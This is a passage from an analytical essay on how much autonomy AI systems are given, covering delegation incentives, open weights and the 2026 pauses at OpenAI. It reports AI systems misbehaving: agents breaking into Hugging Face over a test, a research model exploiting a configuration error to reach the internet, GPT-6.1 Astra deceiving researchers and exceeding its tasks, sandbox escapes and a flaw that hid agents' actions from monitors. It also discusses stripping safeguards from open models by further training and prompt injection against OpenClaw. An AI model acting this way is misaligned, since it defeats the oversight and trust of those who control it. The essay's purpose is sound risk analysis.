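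AI companies have an especially strong incentive to delegate, because AI can help them build better AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI, and that this speeds up its work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more code. In terms of the invented example, each check now also takes up the time of everyone waiting for it.

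Anthropic measures this delegation with its R&D Automation Index, which has six levels, from no AI involvement to AI working without human involvement. At the level called "leads", Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

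To build the index, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into 542 categories, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude researched how staff carried out the tasks, and separate Claude models rated how much of the work was automated. The models might be poor judges of their own contribution. The index also can't show how much of the increase came from better models rather than from staff becoming more willing to delegate.

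At any one time in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Monitoring software checks their actions before they happen, and it analysed over a billion decisions that month. Having people spend ten seconds on each would have taken about 17,000 full-time employees. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, but people see only around 50 of them.

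METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, though these estimates came from informal polls and interviews.

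METR also found that the acceleration came largely from people using AI as a research assistant, with the researchers still in control. A company can therefore gain a great deal from AI without giving it much autonomy. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Outsiders can't easily check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

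### Competition between companies and states

Competition makes it harder for a company to be more careful than its own interests require. Suppose two companies sell the software changes in the invented example, and each change costs $30 to make. At an error rate of 1%, the company that checks its changes spends $50 on each one. Its rival, which doesn't check, spends $30 and loses an average of $10 to errors, so it can charge less. Customers who care only about price will choose the rival, even though outsiders lose an average of $1,000 on every change it sells.

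In this example, competition drives out companies that would have kept checking below the 2% threshold, but it doesn't change the threshold itself. Competition can also reward caution if customers notice failures and take their business elsewhere, as airline passengers might after a crash. This works badly for harms that are rare, hidden or borne by someone other than the customer.

Anthropic uses a similar argument about AI development. According to The Next Web, it favours a slowdown that several companies and countries could verify, because a laboratory that paused alone would only change who leads. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to continue, but it could still be right. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down in September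 2026, while METR was examining a company that was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

States may be under even more pressure. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic incentives to bring AI into some defence and sensitive government work that is currently too complex or costly for it. If a missile will arrive in thirty seconds and an officer needs a minute to approve a response, a state that requires approval cannot respond in time. Two rival states might both prefer that people approve every use of force, but neither could easily confirm that the other was keeping an agreement to require this, because changing the software settings could remove the approval step overnight.

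States also have strong reasons to limit how much they delegate to AI systems. A weapon that attacks the wrong target could start a war, and no government wants an army that might disobey it. Rivalry is therefore most likely to increase autonomy where speed decides the outcome and leaders think an error would be survivable.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people might lose control through delegation even if no AI system ever tried to take it. The paper starts from the fact that companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This gives people influence beyond their votes, because they can strike, emigrate or refuse to obey.

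AI could end companies' and governments' dependence on human workers one task at a time. A company replaces its clerks because software is cheaper, and a government that can tax AI companies needs less revenue from taxing wages. Each decision makes sense to whoever makes it. But as people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to resist losing it in another. Companies that relied mostly on AI could lobby for laws that suited them, and citizens whose work nobody needed would have less power to object. Eventually people might be unable to change course, even if every AI system had done what its owner asked.

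This process is hard to place on the chart because no single system has to enter the critical regime. A regulator who examined each act of delegation separately might reasonably approve all of them. The process also differs from Carlsmith's long-term correlation, in which AI agents seek power at different times, because the agents in Kulveit and colleagues' argument don't need to seek power.

People's influence may not depend so heavily on their usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work, yet in democracies they keep their votes and often do well out of public spending. But the younger people around them still do the work and expect to grow old themselves. States that live off oil revenue come closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Many of them give their citizens little say in government, though Norway is an exception.

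People also might not let the process continue. An electricity company that replaced its engineers with AI could hire them back the next year, but after twenty years there might be nobody left who had run the grid without AI. People would have to reverse course while it was still easy, when they might see little reason to do so.

### Where autonomy lags behind capability

Many organisations are slow to delegate, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June. Among companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, the share using AI agents at scale in at least one part of the business rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Among smaller organisations it stayed at about 22%. Smaller organisations can buy many of the same models, so their use of agents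 should have risen too if capability alone determined delegation.

About one respondent in five said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. The share who attributed any of their organisation's profits to AI was unchanged, at 37%. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but only 14% of those surveyed in 2026 said it had. These results suggest that the process Kulveit and colleagues describe has not gone far in most companies.

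The survey measured how widely companies use agents, not how much freedom the agents have. A company could use agents in every department and still require approval for every action. Averages can also hide rapid change in particular fields. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing platform GitHub showing signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

Even programmers were giving agents less autonomy than the agents could apparently handle. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, but when Anthropic studied Claude Code, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. The comparison is loose, because METR's figure is how long a person would need, and a model may finish the same task much faster. Anthropic still concluded that there was a significant "deployment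 overhang", its term for the gap between the autonomy models can manage and the autonomy people give them.

In the same study, Anthropic estimated that 80% of the actions agents took through other companies' software had at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that only 0.8% were irreversible. Claude classified the actions and could not see everything Anthropic's customers had built. In a sample of nearly a million actions, 0.8% is about 8,000, although an irreversible action can be as minor as emailing a customer.

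An overhang offers little lasting protection because people can remove it without waiting for a better model. Anthropic changed its default in August, only six months after the study.

Liability is a more deliberate restraint. If the company in the invented example had to compensate outsiders in full, it would keep checking until the error rate fell below 0.02%, as society would want. But a company can't pay more than it has. If paying $10,000 in compensation would bankrupt it, it would stop checking at about 0.18%, nine times the rate society would want. Liability is weakest for irreversible catastrophes, which could cost far more than any company owns and might leave no one able to sue.

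### A tendency that policy can change

There is a strong tendency to give more capable systems more autonomy, because the people who decide to delegate usually keep the savings and bear only part of the risk. But capability alone doesn't determine how much autonomy a system gets. Organisations that could buy the same models delegated at very different rates, and developers sometimes put the tightest restrictions on their most capable models. The granted-power view may be right that people can withhold power from a capable system, but they would have to keep withholding it even as they gave up more by doing so.

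In the invented example, the company saves c − eL on each change it doesn't check, which is $10 at an error rate of 1% and $19 at 0.1%. The incentive to skip checks grows as the system improves, but it can never exceed the $20 cost of a check. Governments can counter it by making companies liable for more of the harm or by requiring a person's approval for certain actions, and developers can counter it by making checks cheaper. If a check cost ten cents and still caught every error, the company would keep checking until the error rate fell below 0.01%, even if no law required it. But a check that cheap would almost certainly have to be automated, so people would rely on one AI system to restrain another.

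## Open weights and tools built by others

A developer can keep checks on its model only while it controls how people use the model, which depends on where the model runs and whose software surrounds it. In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs the model on its own computers and offers it through its own website or app. The developer then chooses the model's tools, computing budget and permissions.

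Firms often build another developer's model into their own agent software. The model still runs on the developer's computers, but the software carries out its replies, so the firm and its customers decide whether a reply can delete a file or send an email. If the developer publishes the weights, whoever runs the model controls both the model and what its replies can do.

| | Served by its developer | Served model in another firm's software | Open weights |
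|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the affordances | The developer | The software firm and its users | Whoever runs the model |
| What the developer can limit | Tools, computing budget, permissions and customers | Who may send requests, how many, and which ones the model answers | What the model learns before release, and the terms of its licence |
| What it can watch | Requests, replies and the use of tools | Requests and replies, but not everything the software does with them | Nothing on other people's computers |
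| What it can withdraw | The model or any of its tools | The model, but not the files and passwords the software can use | Nothing that people have already copied |

A licence is a weak limit on how people use an open model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, requires some businesses that sell access to its open model Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement, but TechInformed reports that this condition doesn't cover internal use. Licence terms may restrain a company that Moonshot could sue, but they would probably do little to stop a criminal.

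Withdrawing a served model from somebody else's software can also achieve little. If the software works with several models, the user can connect a different one and leave the files and passwords in place. Access can carry over in the same way when a user upgrades to a stronger model. The upgrade moves the system to the right on the chart of capability and access, and the user may not reconsider whether the stronger model should have the same access.

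### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free AI agent program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. People run it on their own computers, connect it to a model such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, and give it instructions through a messaging app. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes how it can work across a user's files, email, calendar and online accounts, and run commands on the computer. By May 2026, more than 360,000 people had starred the project on GitHub, although a star is a bookmark and doesn't show that the person used the program.

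OpenClaw's access can grow after setup, because the agent can install add-ons called "skills" or change its own code. Fortune (2026) quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, who warns that people could give OpenClaw more authority than they realise. Since the agent decides when to use its skills and how to combine them, a small mistake in its permissions can become a serious one. Jack Luo, a computer science student, said he had set up his agent to explore what it could do, and later found that it had created a dating profile for him and was screening possible matches.

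MITRE (2026), an American research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, found that OpenClaw agents could use stored passwords, send data out and delete files without anyone's approval. In January, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the public internet. Outsiders could use them to obtain passwords for the connected applications, and so gain access that the owners had meant to give only to an agent.

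Outsiders may be able to direct an agent even without an exposed control panel. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) quotes an early warning from the security firm Snyk that giving an agent this kind of access is "one prompt injection away from disaster". In a prompt injection, somebody hides an instruction in a web page or message, and the agent follows it as if its user had written it.

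None of this access threatens irreversible harm by itself, but neither the companies that built the models nor any regulator chose to grant it. Defenders of the granted-power view propose keeping AI systems safe by withholding access. That would depend on everyone who installs a program like OpenClaw, and many of them can't judge what they are granting.

### Why a release can't be undone

A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a model it hosts can switch the model off. If it has published the weights, other people will still have copies they can pass on, even after the company deletes the weights from its website. Anyone who wants the flaw can keep using the old version after the company publishes a repaired one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this irreversibility makes everything a developer does before release more important.

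Publishing a model's weights is irreversible even if the model is too weak to do much harm. But once a capable model is published, it can be used at every level of access, up to the greatest that any user can provide. When a developer decides how capable an open model to publish, it is therefore also making its last decision about that model's access.

Safeguards do little to change this. A filter that runs alongside the model is a separate program, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls such safeguards trivial for users to disable. Developers can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, but this training adjusts the model's parameters, and anyone who has the parameters can adjust them again. According to the same paper, people have made thousands of versions of open models specifically to remove safeguards. It concludes that enough further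 training can undo any model's safeguards, so techniques for resisting tampering can only make them harder to remove.

Further training can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that ordinary, harmless datasets have had this effect. A hospital that trained an open model on its own paperwork might make the model less cautious without knowing it.

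A developer could remove dangerous topics from the training data so that the model never acquires the capability, instead of training it to refuse. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, mentions evidence that this holds up better against tampering, whereas further training on fewer than 100 examples has reversed some tamper-resistance techniques. But filtering is harder for skills with many legitimate uses. For example, a model that learns to find and repair software faults also learns much of what it would need to exploit them.

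### How far open models trail

The strongest closed models have generally been ahead of the strongest open ones. Epoch AI estimates that open models trailed by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared them on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For each day in that period, it took the best open model available and counted back to the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better.

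An open model could count as having caught up even if it was probably somewhat worse. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test scores, and the open model needed to come out ahead in only 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Even six months may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their most capable models. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated a lag of three months for the period since January 2023, so its figures don't show open models catching up.

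In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI measured only hacking skill and found that two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks and ten attempts at longer attacks such as The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network attack. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched February's Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, but on the network attack it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. DeepSeek's model was five months behind on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than a Claude model that was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even then, so its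 lag there was longer than the headline range suggests.

AISI warns against inferring anything about other capabilities from these results. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that, on one test of biological knowledge, an open model from OpenAI scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model in August 2025. AISI also says its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking skill that it saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

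In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their tests of Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview did so in three of ten.

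An open model may therefore succeed at a task once long before it can do it reliably. On a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the leading models did so for about 20 of the flaws. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag in hacking skill at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the leading open model on its hacking index.

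### How long one developer's restraint lasts

Suppose a company finishes a model in January that could do serious harm with wide access, and offers it only to a few closely monitored customers. In July, somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The company's restrictions have kept that level of capability from spreading for about six months. It can go on restricting its own model, but anyone with enough hardware can now run the other one and connect it to whatever they like.

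The company's next model might be more capable and could stay restricted for another six months. A company that restricts its models can therefore keep the most advanced capability at any given time away from most people, but it delays wide access to each level of capability by only about as long as open models lag behind closed ones. The delay would be longer if open developers learn partly from closed models, since they would learn less from a model kept private.

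Nearly every open developer also has to show restraint. If five of them could publish a model at some dangerous level and each had an independent 90% chance of holding back, there would be only a 59% chance that all five did.

However, publishing weights doesn't immediately let everyone use them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if each took only half a byte, the model would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly 90 times as much as a laptop with 16 gigabytes has. Scarce hardware also limits how many copies one person can run, and so how many attempts those copies can make.

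People can rent the hardware, and open models are often cheap to run. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with either Claude model. The company that owns the computers can refuse a customer, but this protection may be temporary. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the best models from at most a year earlier.

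Open developers may also become more cautious. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it carried out safety evaluations, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security companies took part and that Z.ai then published the weights. Two weeks is short compared with a lag of several months. Withholding weights entirely would matter much more, and some companies have done this for particular models. Epoch's data list Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through their developers, although both companies had published the weights of other models.

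Theft could remove the lag, because someone who steals the weights of a closed model gets the newest model at once. The developer loses the same controls over the stolen copy as if it had published the weights. Fewer people would have the weights than after a public release, but the developer might not know that anyone had them. A developer that relies on withholding access must therefore protect the weights as carefully as it limits the model's tools.

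### The case for openness

Open models can help defenders, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face. When its staff tried to analyse records of the break-in with leading closed models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company instead ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept stolen passwords and the attacker's data from leaving its systems. The think tank ORF Middle East argues more generally that American companies offer their most capable hacking models only to a few hundred approved organisations, though nobody choosing those organisations can know who will be attacked next.

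It is less clear that defenders gain more than attackers. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos replies that criminals can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. A result from Epoch supports Papadatos. GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Faster updates would narrow the attackers' advantage, but hospitals often have equipment that is hard to update.

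Openness has other benefits that don't depend on who wins this race. Outside researchers can study the internals of an open model, and AISI says some of its safety research requires access to weights. People who depend on an open model don't have to worry that its developer will change it or take it away. If only a few companies had highly capable AI, they would have great power over everyone else. On the balance view, spreading capability more widely could also make it harder for any one AI system to overpower the rest. But wider access would put more systems in the hands of people who might not restrain them.

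In 2024, Sayash Kapoor (a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*) and other researchers argued that critics of open models should demonstrate their marginal risk, meaning the harm these models make possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools, such as search engines and closed models. This demand is reasonable because, if a criminal could do the same thing just as easily without an open model, withholding the model would deprive honest users of a great deal without protecting anyone.

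Later evidence makes marginal risk easier to estimate for hacking. The jump from step 11 to step 17 of The Last Ones is a rough measure of what Kimi K3 added to the open models people already had. It added no skill beyond that of the leading closed models, but people could use it without a provider watching. Such comparisons can still miss some of the harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, which wouldn't show up in the open model's own score.

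The measured risk of a release also depends on the baseline. Suppose that each new open model raises the risk of some disaster by 5% compared with the models already available. Nobody could object strongly to any single release, but after ten releases the risk would be 63% higher. A regulator could catch this cumulative increase by comparing each new model with those available on a fixed date, as well as with its immediate predecessor. It would have to do so before the release, because the weights can't be recalled afterwards.

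## Whether there is a time to study capable systems before they hold power

A developer may have time to study a capable model before giving it wide access. This period begins when systems become capable enough to be worth studying and ends when one of them could cause harm that people can't reverse.

When this period begins depends on what people want from the systems. Researchers have already learned from models that could not have taken over anything. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, showed that agents would break into another company's computers over a test. A model that could do safety research itself would be more valuable, but it would have to be more capable, so the period for that use would begin later.

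When the time for study ends depends on which of the three views is right. If the granted-power view is right, people choose when it ends. If the capability view is right, it ends once systems reach a certain level of capability. If the balance view is right, better defences can postpone the end.

The dates could also come in the wrong order. If a failure of the mediocre grid model could permanently leave a country without electricity, that model would already be in the critical regime, but researchers could learn little from it about more capable systems.

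### How long the window could last

Suppose that a single number measured capability, and that it doubled every d months. If systems become dangerous at r times the level at which they become worth studying, the window lasts

d · log₂(r) months.

With d = 4, the window lasts 12 months if r = 8 and 24 months if r = 64. Because growth is exponential, making the dangerous level eight times higher adds only a year. Halving the pace of progress doubles the length of any window.

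Defences may improve during the window too. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, makes this point in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). He expects people who use AI to become better at defending themselves and at working out how to control AI. Suppose that better defences double the capability a system needs for irreversible harm every m months. The window then lasts

log₂(r) / (1/d − 1/m) months,

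as long as m is greater than d. If defences improved as fast as capability, it would never close. But AI may also speed up AI research, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

| Assumption | Window if r = 8 | Window if r = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability doubles every 4 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Capability doubles every 6 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| Capability doubles every 4 months, and defences every 12 | 18 months | 36 months |
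| The first doubling takes 4 months, and each later one 20% less time than the last | 10 months | 15 months |

None of these figures is a forecast, because nobody knows r or has a single measure of capability. One possible substitute is the length of task a system can complete, which METR and others already track. In the discussion under his post, Barak reads METR's results as showing that task length roughly quadruples every year, which would make d six months.

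But task length is a poor measure of power. An employee can reset an administrator's password in two minutes and may need a year to write a novel, yet a system that could only reset the password would be more dangerous to the company than one that could only write the novel. A model that completes tasks eight times as long is not eight times as hard to stop, and its score on programming tasks doesn't show how it would fare against people trying to stop it.

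Barak also expects skills such as hacking and making biological weapons to reach dangerous levels at different times. Each threat would then have its own period for study, and the one that ended first would matter most.

### Putting capable systems to work on safety

The most hopeful use of the window is to have AI systems do much of the safety research themselves, which Carlsmith calls "AI for AI safety". This requires systems that are strong enough to speed up the research greatly but too weak to defeat the people supervising them.

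In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith argues that such a period will probably exist. He focuses on AI that can do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He expects that any AI able to cause a loss of control could also do this, and that it would probably need to solve a version of the alignment problem for itself eventually, for example before building a successor. So somebody will probably have AI capable of this research for at least some time before a loss of control.

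"Some time" could be two years or a week. The argument is also stronger for a deliberate takeover by a generally capable system than for other disasters. A system that could do little besides hack power stations, or a weak system with too much access, might cause irreversible harm without being useful to alignment researchers.

A system capable of doing alignment research might still not do it when asked. One that wanted power could sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas. An honest one might lack good examples to learn from, because alignment is a young field. People might also be unable to tell good research from bad. Carlsmith is more hopeful about research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs than about conceptual arguments, which they can evaluate only by thinking about them. He would automate the checkable research first and use it to find better ways to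 evaluate conceptual arguments.

The other difficulty is that the same systems can also speed up capability research, which leaves less time to study them. Carlsmith thinks the most frightening scenarios are those in which AI accelerates this research while safety research still depends on the slow work of a small number of people. He therefore wants developers to restrain capability progress as well, though he doubts the world could sustain a long global pause.

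The two approaches support each other. Suppose safety researchers would need ten years at their present speed to finish the necessary work. If the window lasts 12 months, AI has to make their work ten times faster. If developers slow down so that capability doubles every eight months instead of every four, the window lasts 24 months and AI has to make the work only five times faster.

### Does gradual progress remove the difficulty?

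Studying capable systems before they hold power is useful only if the lessons still apply once the systems are able to take over, when the first attempt at alignment has to work. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before" and "after" a takeover becomes possible, and consider it the central difficulty in aligning a superintelligence.

In the online material for their book, they compare the problem to choosing a dictator. Suppose you were thinking of putting your co-worker Bob in charge of the country. You could make him mock dictator of your town first, but he would know that the townspeople could still stop him, so his good behaviour there would tell you little about what he would do with an army.

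Barak thinks this picture is too "binary". In his version there are many Bobs, each a little more capable than the last. One works as an intern, a later one manages a team, and another actually runs a town. If the Bobs had bad intentions, he expects people would see larger and larger failures long before any Bob ran the world. People might still explain these failures away, but he says they would then have had many chances and missed them all.

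One commenter under Barak's post answered that gradual progress doesn't close the gap. However slow the progress, the methods people develop while they can observe their failures and survive them must still work once a failure would be fatal. A defender of MIRI's *The Problem* made the same argument using the example of a city that raises a dragon. The dragon might take ten years to grow instead of a day, but once it can defeat the army, the city has to rely on what it learned when the dragon was too young to do so.

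This is a good reply to anyone who thinks gradual progress guarantees safety, but it doesn't show that the lessons will probably fail. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so the fact that two situations differ proves little unless we know how they differ. The critic accepted that one difference is especially worrying: an AI that wanted power would have a reason to hide this until it could win.

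The writer who described the dragon also gave a concrete illustration of the other differences. Suppose that two dozen things change between the two sides of the gap. Researchers notice twelve of them early, in a milder form, and anticipate six more, but the last six surprise them. Even without those six surprises, if each of the solutions to the other 18 had an independent 95% chance of working, the chance that all 18 would work is only about 40%.

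That calculation assumes that every failure is fatal and that failures are independent. People could survive some failures if several safeguards protected against the same danger. But some surprises have no milder form that people could learn from first. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769, about 70 years after the first commercial steam pump. Nobody had learned about brakes from working with pumps, and he is said to have crashed the vehicle into a wall.

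#### Systems that hide their intentions

Some dangerous behaviour may become impossible to study even before AI systems can take over. Another commenter under the post considered systems that secretly want power and are willing to let a later system seize it. Suppose these systems can hide reliably once they reach capability X, but can take over only at a much higher capability, Y. Researchers can then catch and study only those below X, but their methods have to work up to Y. The systems they catch may also be unrepresentative, because they are the ones that hide badly.

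If X is 4 times the level at which study begins, Y is 64 times that level, and d = 4, the formula for the window gives researchers 24 months before a takeover is possible, but only 8 months in which they can catch a system that is hiding.

Researchers might provoke a hidden system into revealing itself by making it think it could win. In an example from the same discussion, an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI will attack once it believes the chance has reached 23%. Nothing seems wrong for the first 22 days. If a developer could make the AI overestimate its chance by five points, it would attack on day 18, when its real chance of success would be 18%.

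Nobody should run that experiment on day 18. To run it on day 1, when the real chance is 1%, the developer would have to make the AI overestimate its chance by 22 percentage points. An earlier test is safer, but it requires a larger deception, which a capable system is more likely to detect.

Barak answers that several companies will run many copies of many models, rather than one AI making one calculation, and that if some of them act on bad intentions too early, people will catch them. This is plausible, and the incidents of 2026 show that agents do misbehave in ways people can detect. But one of his co-authors on a study of such behaviour expects the observed rate of misbehaviour to fall towards zero whether or not the underlying problem has gone away, as models get better at recognising tests and developers train them against whatever misbehaviour they find.

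#### Would three years be enough?

A critic of *The Problem* argued that its case for near-certain catastrophe depends on very fast progress. If AI systems were about as good as people at programming, AI research and computer security for several years before far stronger systems appeared, the stronger ones would arrive in a very different world. The critic thought a three-year gap would make it much harder to say whether AI would take over, and estimated that it would make a takeover about a third as likely.

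A defender of MIRI's position doubted that anyone could predict such a period with much confidence, and found the proposed ways of using it to avoid disaster far-fetched. Neither side derived its answer from data. In the simple model, a three-year window requires r = 512 if capability doubles every four months (d = 4), but only r = 64 if it doubles every six. Even if the estimate is wrong, the critic's more general point holds that an argument that AI will be catastrophic should say what people would do with those years and why those efforts would fail.

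### Attempts to hold access back in 2026

OpenAI twice interrupted its own work in 2026 because of what its models could do. In August, the company was dealing with the attack on Hugging Face and had early evidence that its coming model Astra might have reached the level of hacking skill that OpenAI calls Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company slowed down because the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

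In the August pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that the company held back its largest planned run for longer. In the meantime, it trained smaller models to see how they behaved and to collect more evidence of alignment. A study window is supposed to let developers learn from a weaker system in this way before they build a stronger one.

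Then, in September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, and NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that it also stopped using them internally. It resumed both on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public did not learn that it had ended until 23 October.

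| What OpenAI held back | For how long | What it did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, in August | Two weeks | Strengthened and attacked its own research environments, and expanded monitoring |
| Reinforcement learning on its most capable models, and their internal use, in September | 11 days | Had agents look for ways out, repaired what they found, and removed internet access from training |
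| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, from late September | OpenAI scrapped this version and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later | Worked on stronger safeguards |

During its September pause, OpenAI told teams of agents to break out of its sandboxes. The agents found software flaws that nobody had known about and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. According to ANI, these weaknesses let agents escape, move between systems, get onto the live internet and contact other agents they should not have been able to reach. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's programmers had fixed the cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version.

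OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially" use while hiding from its monitors. Harder routes may still exist, and a more capable model may find them easy to use. The exercise also tested the containment more than the model. Fixing a flaw closes a way out but doesn't explain why the research model looked for one.

Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has repaired all those that affected its production safeguards. The two organisations had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October, The Straits Times reports.

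#### The model OpenAI did not release

GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of people learning about a model's propensities before giving it wide access. OpenAI had expected it to improve most at handling tasks without human help, so customers would probably have given it more autonomy if it had been released. Citing a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model was not good enough at staying within its authority or at telling users what work it had done.

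The tests found these failings while they were still survivable, as Barak would expect. But GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved visibly, so the results are less reassuring about a system that behaves well until it can win.

The replacement came out on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra follows users' directions more closely when it creates documents and spreadsheets. But a model that formats a spreadsheet as asked may still ignore a limit on its access. The release came days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. These facts show how much a company could lose by waiting, though they don't prove that competition set the date.

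#### What the pauses bought

The two pauses in training lasted 25 days in total. Even if every developer had stopped for all 25 days, a 12-month window would have grown by only about 7%. But only OpenAI stopped, and it paused only some of its work. According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that companies and countries need tools for coordinating the pace of development.

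A pause can still be valuable if people use it for something they could not otherwise do. In 11 days OpenAI found escape routes that it had missed while training continued. But it could have looked for them at any time, and the need for an emergency search suggests that it had not made very good use of the time it had to study its systems. Concern inside the AI companies had been growing since July. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, told Axios that researchers had come to see the problem as more widespread and longer-standing than they first thought (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

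A configuration error ended the separation of capability from access for the research model, and a decision to release a newer version ended it for Astra. When a developer keeps a model from the public, other companies end the separation by publishing open models of similar ability, which recent estimates suggest takes roughly four to seven months.

### The developer's own staff get access first

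Restrictions on release affect customers. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* reports that at first only users chosen by the American government could try OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. That rule could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, in which GPT-5.6 Sol played a part, because the agents involved were running in OpenAI's own tests.

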